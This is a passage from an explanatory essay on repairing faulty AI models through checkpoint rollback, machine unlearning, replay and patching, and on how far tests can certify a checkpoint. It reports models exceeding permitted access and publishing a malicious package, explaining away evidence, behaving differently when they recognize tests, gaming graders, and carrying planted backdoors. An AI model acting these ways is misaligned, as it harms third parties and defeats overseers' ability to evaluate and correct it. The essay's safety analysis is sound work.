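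| 60,000 | Every 10,000 steps | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 60,000 | Every 1,000 steps | 59,000 | 41,000 |
| 60,000 | Only the finished model | None | 100,000 |

Saving checkpoints ten times as often spares the developer 9,000 steps in this example, but takes ten times the storage. Most of the work remains either way, because the developer still has to repeat the faulty step and the 40,000 steps after it. This assumes that the engineers have correctly identified when the fault began and that the checkpoint has no other faults.

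### Splitting the data so that less needs retraining

Privacy law gave researchers a reason to make such repairs cheaper. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to erase their personal data, and a model trained on that data may have memorized some of it. *Machine unlearning* means removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, set a strict standard for removing a training example's influence from a model. The same training recipe can produce many different models, so they required unlearning to produce the same possible models, with the same probabilities, as training without the example. Researchers call methods that meet standards like this exact unlearning. Retraining from scratch without the example meets the standard automatically.

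Their faster method, SISA, stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training.

1. Divide the data into separate parts, called shards.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and never let the models exchange information.
3. Divide each shard into slices. Train on the first slice, save the weights, then train on the first two together, and continue until the model has used the whole shard.
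4. To answer a question, ask all the models and combine their answers, for example by majority vote.

If someone asks to have an example deleted, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the weights saved before that example's slice was added.

Suppose the training data is split into four shards of four slices each, with one model per shard. Each model trains on one slice, then two, three and four, which takes ten units of work, or 40 for all four models. If the deleted example was in the last slice of its shard, the developer repeats only the final four units, a tenth of the total. If it was in the first slice, the developer repeats all ten. The average over the four slices is 7.5 units, so most of the saving comes from the shards, which alone reduce the work from 40 units to ten.

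The savings shrink as requests accumulate. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, handling one deletion could at best be 510 times faster than full retraining. But for eight deletions from the simple Purchase dataset, Bourtoule and colleagues reported a speedup of 4.63 times, with a loss of less than two percentage points in accuracy. For 39 deletions from ImageNet, a much harder image dataset, the speedup was 1.36 times. Accuracy, measured by whether the right label was among the system's top five guesses, also fell by 19.45 percentage points because each model had seen too few examples. Starting each model from a pretrained network cut the loss to about two points, but the deletion guarantee then covers only the data used after pretraining.

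A large language model would have the same weakness. Twenty models each trained on a twentieth of the text would probably be much worse than one trained on all of it, and the developer would have to run all twenty for every question. Researchers are still working on SISA with smaller networks. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts it to convolutional networks, a common design for recognizing images, so that a developer can remove a whole category without retraining everything.

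One of their ideas is that a developer who can guess which data it will have to delete can arrange the data so that those deletions require less retraining. A developer with one large model, rather than several separate ones, could similarly leave its least trusted data until late in training, so that more of the earlier checkpoints would be clean.

### Replaying a run without the deleted examples

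A more recent method keeps a single model and records its training in enough detail to repeat it. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that writes a 32-byte record for every small batch. The record includes the random seed, the learning rate and the training step, and a separate list gives the examples in order. For a model with 2.8 billion weights, the log and the list took 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint.

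When someone asks for examples to be deleted, the system finds the first step that used any of them and loads the latest checkpoint from before that step. Then it replays the rest of the run without those examples.

Deleting a training example can shift the later ones into different batches. Suppose the batches were A, B, C, D and E, F, G, H, and the developer deletes C. If the program closes the gap, E moves into the first batch, the second begins with F, and every later batch changes too. Abdullah X's system leaves a blank in C's place, so the other examples stay in their original batches. It also adds up the errors in each batch instead of averaging them, because with an average, deleting one example of four would raise the influence of each of the others from a quarter to a third.

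Abdullah X tested the system by comparing two ways of deleting examples. One run used the original data but gave the chosen examples no weight, and the replay used data with those examples physically removed. The model weights and optimizer state matched bit for bit in every test. The tests covered four patterns of deletion in a model with 160 million weights, a random 5% of the examples in the 2.8-billion-weight model, and 400 of 4,000 examples in a Llama model with about a billion weights. The two runs shared most of their code, so an error in that code could have affected both.

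On the smallest model, closing the gaps left by the deleted examples gave different final weights from leaving them open in all four cases. Both methods train without the deleted examples, so a developer has to say which one it means by "the model without this data" before anyone can check the claim.

The replay saved almost no time when the deleted examples were scattered. For the 2.8-billion-weight model it took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training. If *m* deleted examples are spread at random through a single pass over the data, the share of the run to repeat is on average about *m*/(*m* + 1), even if a checkpoint was saved just before the first of them. That is half the run for one example and 95% for 20. In the 100,000-step run above, with a checkpoint every 10,000 steps, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 scattered examples falls in the first 10,000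 steps, in which case the developer has to restart from the beginning. Removing a faulty batch takes much less computation if it arrived all at once, late in training. When the deleted examples came late in the smallest model's run, the system had to repeat 41% of the steps.

*Form and Function* (2026) tests a less demanding compromise, in which the developer keeps and replays only a recent window of data. This can come close to exact removal if the deleted data lies inside the window, because the replay rebuilds the optimizer state as well as the weights. Replay had the lowest error of any practical method in 40 of 108 test configurations, but it is less effective for older data, whose influence has already spread.

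Abdullah X's method also requires the developer to have kept the log from the beginning of training, so it can't help with a model already trained without one. All the tests ran on a single GPU and replayed short periods of further training, not a large model's original pretraining.

Even a perfect replay may not change what the model does. In the Llama test, Abdullah X compared the model's scores on the 400 deleted examples with and without training on them. The scores were nearly identical, with their cumulative distributions at most 1.5 percentage points apart. The training may have taught the model little about those examples, and nobody had tested beforehand whether it had. The medicine developer's base model may already have learned the same bad advice from web pages, in which case removing the faulty batch would leave some of it in place.

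Retraining also needs a different correction when the fault isn't in the data. OpenAI's sycophantic update seems to have come from the balance between several reward signals, so there were no bad examples to delete. Fixing it by retraining would mean going back to the base model and changing the rewards, since repeating the same training exactly would reproduce the fault.

### Does a patch remove the fault or hide it?

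A developer can patch the weights without a log, a clean checkpoint or the original data. Developers usually do this by fine-tuning the model further on examples of the right behavior. For unwanted text, they can also use gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make that text less likely. Weight editing is a more targeted method that calculates a change to selected weights so that the model gives a different answer about one fact.

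These methods change the model's answers to particular prompts, and many different sets of weights would give the right answers to those prompts. Suppose the medicine developer fine-tunes on 500 English questions with corrected answers, all using the drug's generic name. The model may have learned the correct dose, or it may have learned to give that dose only when a question resembles the 500, and still give the old one to someone who asks in Portuguese or uses a brand name. The developer can't distinguish these two outcomes by testing with the same kind of questions.

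Research on unlearning shows that the worry is justified. Abdullah X cites two 2025 studies. Jiacheng Du and colleagues found that language models can leak substantial private information after supposedly unlearning it. Xiaoyu Xu and colleagues found that behavior a model appeared to have forgotten could sometimes be restored quickly. A model that had never learned the behavior would have to learn it from scratch, so fast recovery suggests that the patch had only suppressed it. Researchers have also deliberately trained models to hide bad behavior, and found that ordinary safety training sometimes failed to remove it.

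Most of this evidence concerns deleting knowledge, so it may not apply equally to correcting advice or changing a model's manner. It also doesn't show that patches always fail. In 2026, Sangyeon Yoon and colleagues proposed reserving the term "machine unlearning" for removing the effect of specified data, and using other terms for suppressing an answer, editing a fact or teaching a model to refuse. A patch may do any of these last three well, but it is misleading for a developer to report one of them as removal.

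Commenting on GPT-6.1 Astra in Science Media Centre's collection of reactions, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford argued that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily deal with the cause, and that developers need evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests. To check this, a team could keep some tests out of the patching process. It could also fine-tune the patched model on a few faulty examples and see how fast the bad advice returns. If it returns after ten examples, but a model that never saw the faulty batch needs hundreds before it gives such advice, the patch has probably only hidden the fault.

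Repeated patches can also interfere with each other, because each one starts from weights that earlier patches have changed. Gradient ascent can make a model unstable, and long series of weight edits can make one forget earlier edits and lose some of its general ability. A later patch may therefore undo an earlier one without anyone noticing. To guard against this, a team has to rerun the tests for every previous patch each time it adds one. After 20 patches, it will have run 210 sets of tests, instead of the 20 needed to test only each new patch. Even then, the tests won't find damage that nobody thought to look for, such as the 128 leftover numbers that made OpenAI Five lose games.

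The case for patching is still strong when the aim is to protect users rather than erase data. Bourtoule and colleagues deliberately excluded using unlearning to deal with poisoned training data, because their guarantee is much stricter than that problem needs. A patient who asks about a dose needs the right answer, whether or not a trace of the wrong one remains in the weights, but someone who has asked for their records to be deleted may care a great deal about such a trace.

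The medicine developer should probably combine remedies. On the first day, it could add a line to the system prompt telling the model to refer questions about this drug to a pharmacist. The next day, it could roll back to an earlier release if an acceptable one predates the faulty batch. Otherwise, it could fine-tune the current model as a stopgap while it retrains from the base without the batch. This follows Chad Fowler's compromise of allowing an emergency edit to a server but marking the server for replacement.

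## How can anyone tell that a stored checkpoint is good?

If the medicine developer retrains from its base model, the new release will inherit any faults in the base. Operators have the same worry about images. They call an image "known-good" once it has passed their checks and, ideally, run for a while without trouble, but it may still have faults that nobody has tested for or noticed.

### What operators check before they approve an image

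The shop's team might put a new image through four checks. Automated tests start a server from the image and place a trial order on it. A vulnerability scanner lists the installed packages and looks up each version in public databases of security flaws. A digital signature lets the servers refuse an image that someone has altered since the team approved it. Finally, the team replaces one of the four servers and watches it for a day before replacing the rest. Operators call this a canary release.

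An image can pass all four and still have a serious flaw. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. It let attackers read pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and private keys. The flaw had been in OpenSSL since version 1.0.1, released in March 2012, but scanners missed it until the disclosure because no database listed it. Every server started from an image with that version was vulnerable, and replacing a suspect server with a fresh copy reproduced the flaw.

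Once Heartbleed was public, though, operators could usually find the affected images from the version number alone. Images with older versions of OpenSSL didn't have the faulty code, but they lacked two years of security fixes.

### How the checks carry over to a model

The table adds rebuilding from source to the operators' four checks and gives the nearest equivalent for a checkpoint.

| Check on an image | Nearest check on a checkpoint | What a pass shows about the checkpoint |
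|---|---|---|
| Signature | Signed hashes of the weight files | Nobody has altered the files since the developer signed them |
| Rebuild from source | Audited training run | The declared data and code produced these weights |
| Vulnerability scan | Nothing as reliable | – |
| Automated tests | Tests of ability, refusals and so on | The model answers those prompts acceptably under test conditions |
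| Trial on one server | Limited release with monitoring | Nobody has noticed a problem among the first users |

The lack of a scan for model faults matters most. Heartbleed was easy to look up by package name and version number, but a fault in a model has no such label and may involve a large share of the weights.

An audit like Open-1B's confirms which data the developer used, but some of that data may be harmful. Donaghy and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, such as an odd phrase. The disclosed data could include harmful documents because much training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish.

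Open-1B's data contains about 450 billion tokens, or 450 million documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. If an attacker got 200 harmful documents into the data, a team that read 10,000 documents chosen at random would have about a 0.4% chance of seeing even one of them. The audit would still correctly confirm that the model had trained on all 200.

### How much can a test rule out?

Developers therefore have to rely mainly on testing how the model behaves. If a fault appears with probability *p* in each answer, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no fault in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, a developer who collects 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of missing the fault. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer needs about 3/*p* answers, or 3,000 in this case.

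That calculation assumes the test prompts can expose the fault. If a backdoor's trigger is one specific sequence of three tokens, and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences, so random prompts will almost certainly never include the right one.

A test suite can also omit an entire kind of situation. In 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target machine. The prompts stated that the exercise had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 systems installed it.

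Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs of a real network, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal activity, gave weak signs that some of its statements didn't match its internal state, which is much less conclusive than checking a version number is for ordinary software.

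Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved using only the permitted systems. The company has since added one but expects that other gaps remain.

Researchers have also found that safety training on chat-style prompts can make a model do well on chat-style tests without stopping it from misbehaving in longer tasks that use tools. A developer that tested the model only in conversation would therefore approve it.

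### Models that recognize a test

A language model can detect signs that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result, whereas a server behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, unless someone has programmed it to do otherwise.

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test before release. The figure shows that the model nearly always had an opportunity to change its behavior because of this, but not whether it did.

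Reading what a model writes while it reasons is one way to find out why it behaved well, but this is becoming less informative. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models in the same test was about 6 minutes.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a programming environment with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Someone who ran only the labeled version would have concluded that the model rarely cheats. The work took only a couple of days and covers one environment, and peralice describes it as tentative.

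Test scores can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it substantially.

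This may be compatible with peralice's result, because the added line mentioned agent behavior, which revealed part of the test's purpose. If so, a sound checkpoint may fail because it misinterprets the test, and a faulty one may pass because it infers what the examiners want.

Developers combine several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behavior, along with the limitations of each. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) draws on the company's experience with earlier models, its knowledge of how it trained the current ones, experiments with deliberately bad training, and its alignment tests. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

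Three researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed that report's section on misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

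### What an older checkpoint still offers

An older checkpoint can't have faults caused by training that came after it, and developers don't need a test to know this. The medicine developer added the faulty batch in post-training, so its base model contains nothing from that batch. The developer can confirm this from the training record, even if the model recognizes every test. This rules out only that one batch, but each earlier checkpoint has also had less of every other kind of training that could have gone wrong.

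A stored checkpoint can also be tested later with methods that didn't exist when it was saved, just as operators in April 2014 could search their stored images for OpenSSL 1.0.1. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated copy of the exercise that had gone wrong and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right about that, Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

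Searching old records again can also be worthwhile. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It then searched a set it had missed and found a fourth, from seven months earlier. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. A developer that deletes old transcripts and checkpoints to save storage can't recheck them.

A previous release also has the advantage that people have used it. If millions of people have put questions to a model for six months, they have tried far more situations than any test suite contains. The developer may have measured the loss of a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining and run a few standard tests on it, but nobody has relied on it. The release is therefore the better candidate for "known-good" in the operators' sense, even though it has had more training that could have gone wrong.

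### Using checkpoints to date a fault

Programmers who keep every old version of a program have a standard way to find the change that broke it. They test the version halfway between the last one known to work and the current one, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. Model developers can search checkpoints the same way. Open-1B has about 810, so ten rounds of testing would be enough to find the two neighboring checkpoints between which a fault appeared.

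Those checkpoints are 100 steps apart, which for most of the run means about 470 million tokens of text. That is still too much for a person to read, but a program could search it for the name of a medicine.

The method depends on judging every tested checkpoint correctly. Suppose a fault shows up in 5% of a checkpoint's answers and the developer asks 50 questions. The developer has an 8% chance of missing the fault. If that happens, the developer would mark the checkpoint as clean, continue the search among later ones, and retrain from one that already has the fault.

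*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 for reward-seeking, a tendency to aim for whatever the grader will score highly. The checkpoints come from early to late in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. The hypothesis is that this kind of training causes reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards leads to higher scores under almost any scoring rule. If so, later checkpoints should respond more strongly to information about the grader. The paper cites earlier work by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who found that the model reasoned more about its grader as the same run progressed.

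If a behavior becomes steadily more common during one stage of training, that stage is probably encouraging it. But when the rise is gradual, there is no last clean checkpoint to return to. Suppose a model games its tests in 1% of answers at the first checkpoint, 4% at the second, 9% at the third and 20% at the last. Going back to the second would reduce the behavior, but repeating the same training from there would probably bring it back. The developer has to change the rewards, and the checkpoint dates mainly help it work out which ones.

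Comparisons between checkpoints can also mislead when one recognizes tests better than the other. peralice ran the same experiment on the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the added line and 53% with it. From 5.1 to 5.2, the rate fell by 23 percentage points without the line and 46 points with it. Half of the apparent improvement with the line therefore comes from how the newer model responds to one sentence in the prompt.

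### When going back doesn't help

Suppose the 200 harmful documents came early in pretraining, and the developer kept only the finished base model from that stage. Every stored checkpoint contains their effect, so comparing checkpoints can't reveal when it began. Repeating the run on the same data would plant the backdoor again. The developer has to find those documents and retrain from scratch without them.

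A fault can also enter the weights long before anyone can see it, so a developer who restores a checkpoint from just before the bad behavior appeared may still keep the fault. A checkpoint from early in pretraining can barely write a coherent paragraph, so it can't give medical advice, good or bad. Some faults may appear only after post-training has taught the model to answer questions. Models with similar test scores can also respond differently to the next stage of training, as Lu and colleagues' six copies showed.

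The remedy is to give each candidate checkpoint the same post-training before testing it, which may reveal a hidden fault. Searching Open-1B's checkpoints this way would take ten rounds of post-training as well as ten rounds of tests. The results could also mislead, because a checkpoint from halfway through pretraining has learned less than the finished base model and may respond differently to the same post-training.

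Sometimes developers can't find when a problem began. Anthropic examined its released models and their training data back to the Claude 4 series to find where Mythos 5 had picked up its habit of explaining away evidence, but found no definite root cause. The habit appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as that training went on. Anthropic takes this to mean that the training tasks don't directly reward it. Going back to an earlier point in reinforcement learning therefore might not have removed it.

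Older models had the habit too. The fourth incident involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, a model several releases older than Mythos 5. The habit has generally become less common with each released Claude model, and the two newest models in Anthropic's comparison had the lowest rates. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced it. For this fault, an older model would probably have been a worse place to start, much as an image from 2011 would have been free of Heartbleed but open to many older attacks.

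The medicine developer's base model was never trained on the faulty batch, but it may have learned the same bad advice from web pages. To find out, the developer could give the base model its usual post-training without the batch, then ask the resulting model about the drug by its generic and brand names, in several languages. If the model still gives the bad advice, the cause is probably in pretraining or elsewhere in the post-training data. Searching the pretraining text for the drug's name would help the developer work out which it is and how far back to go for a checkpoint.
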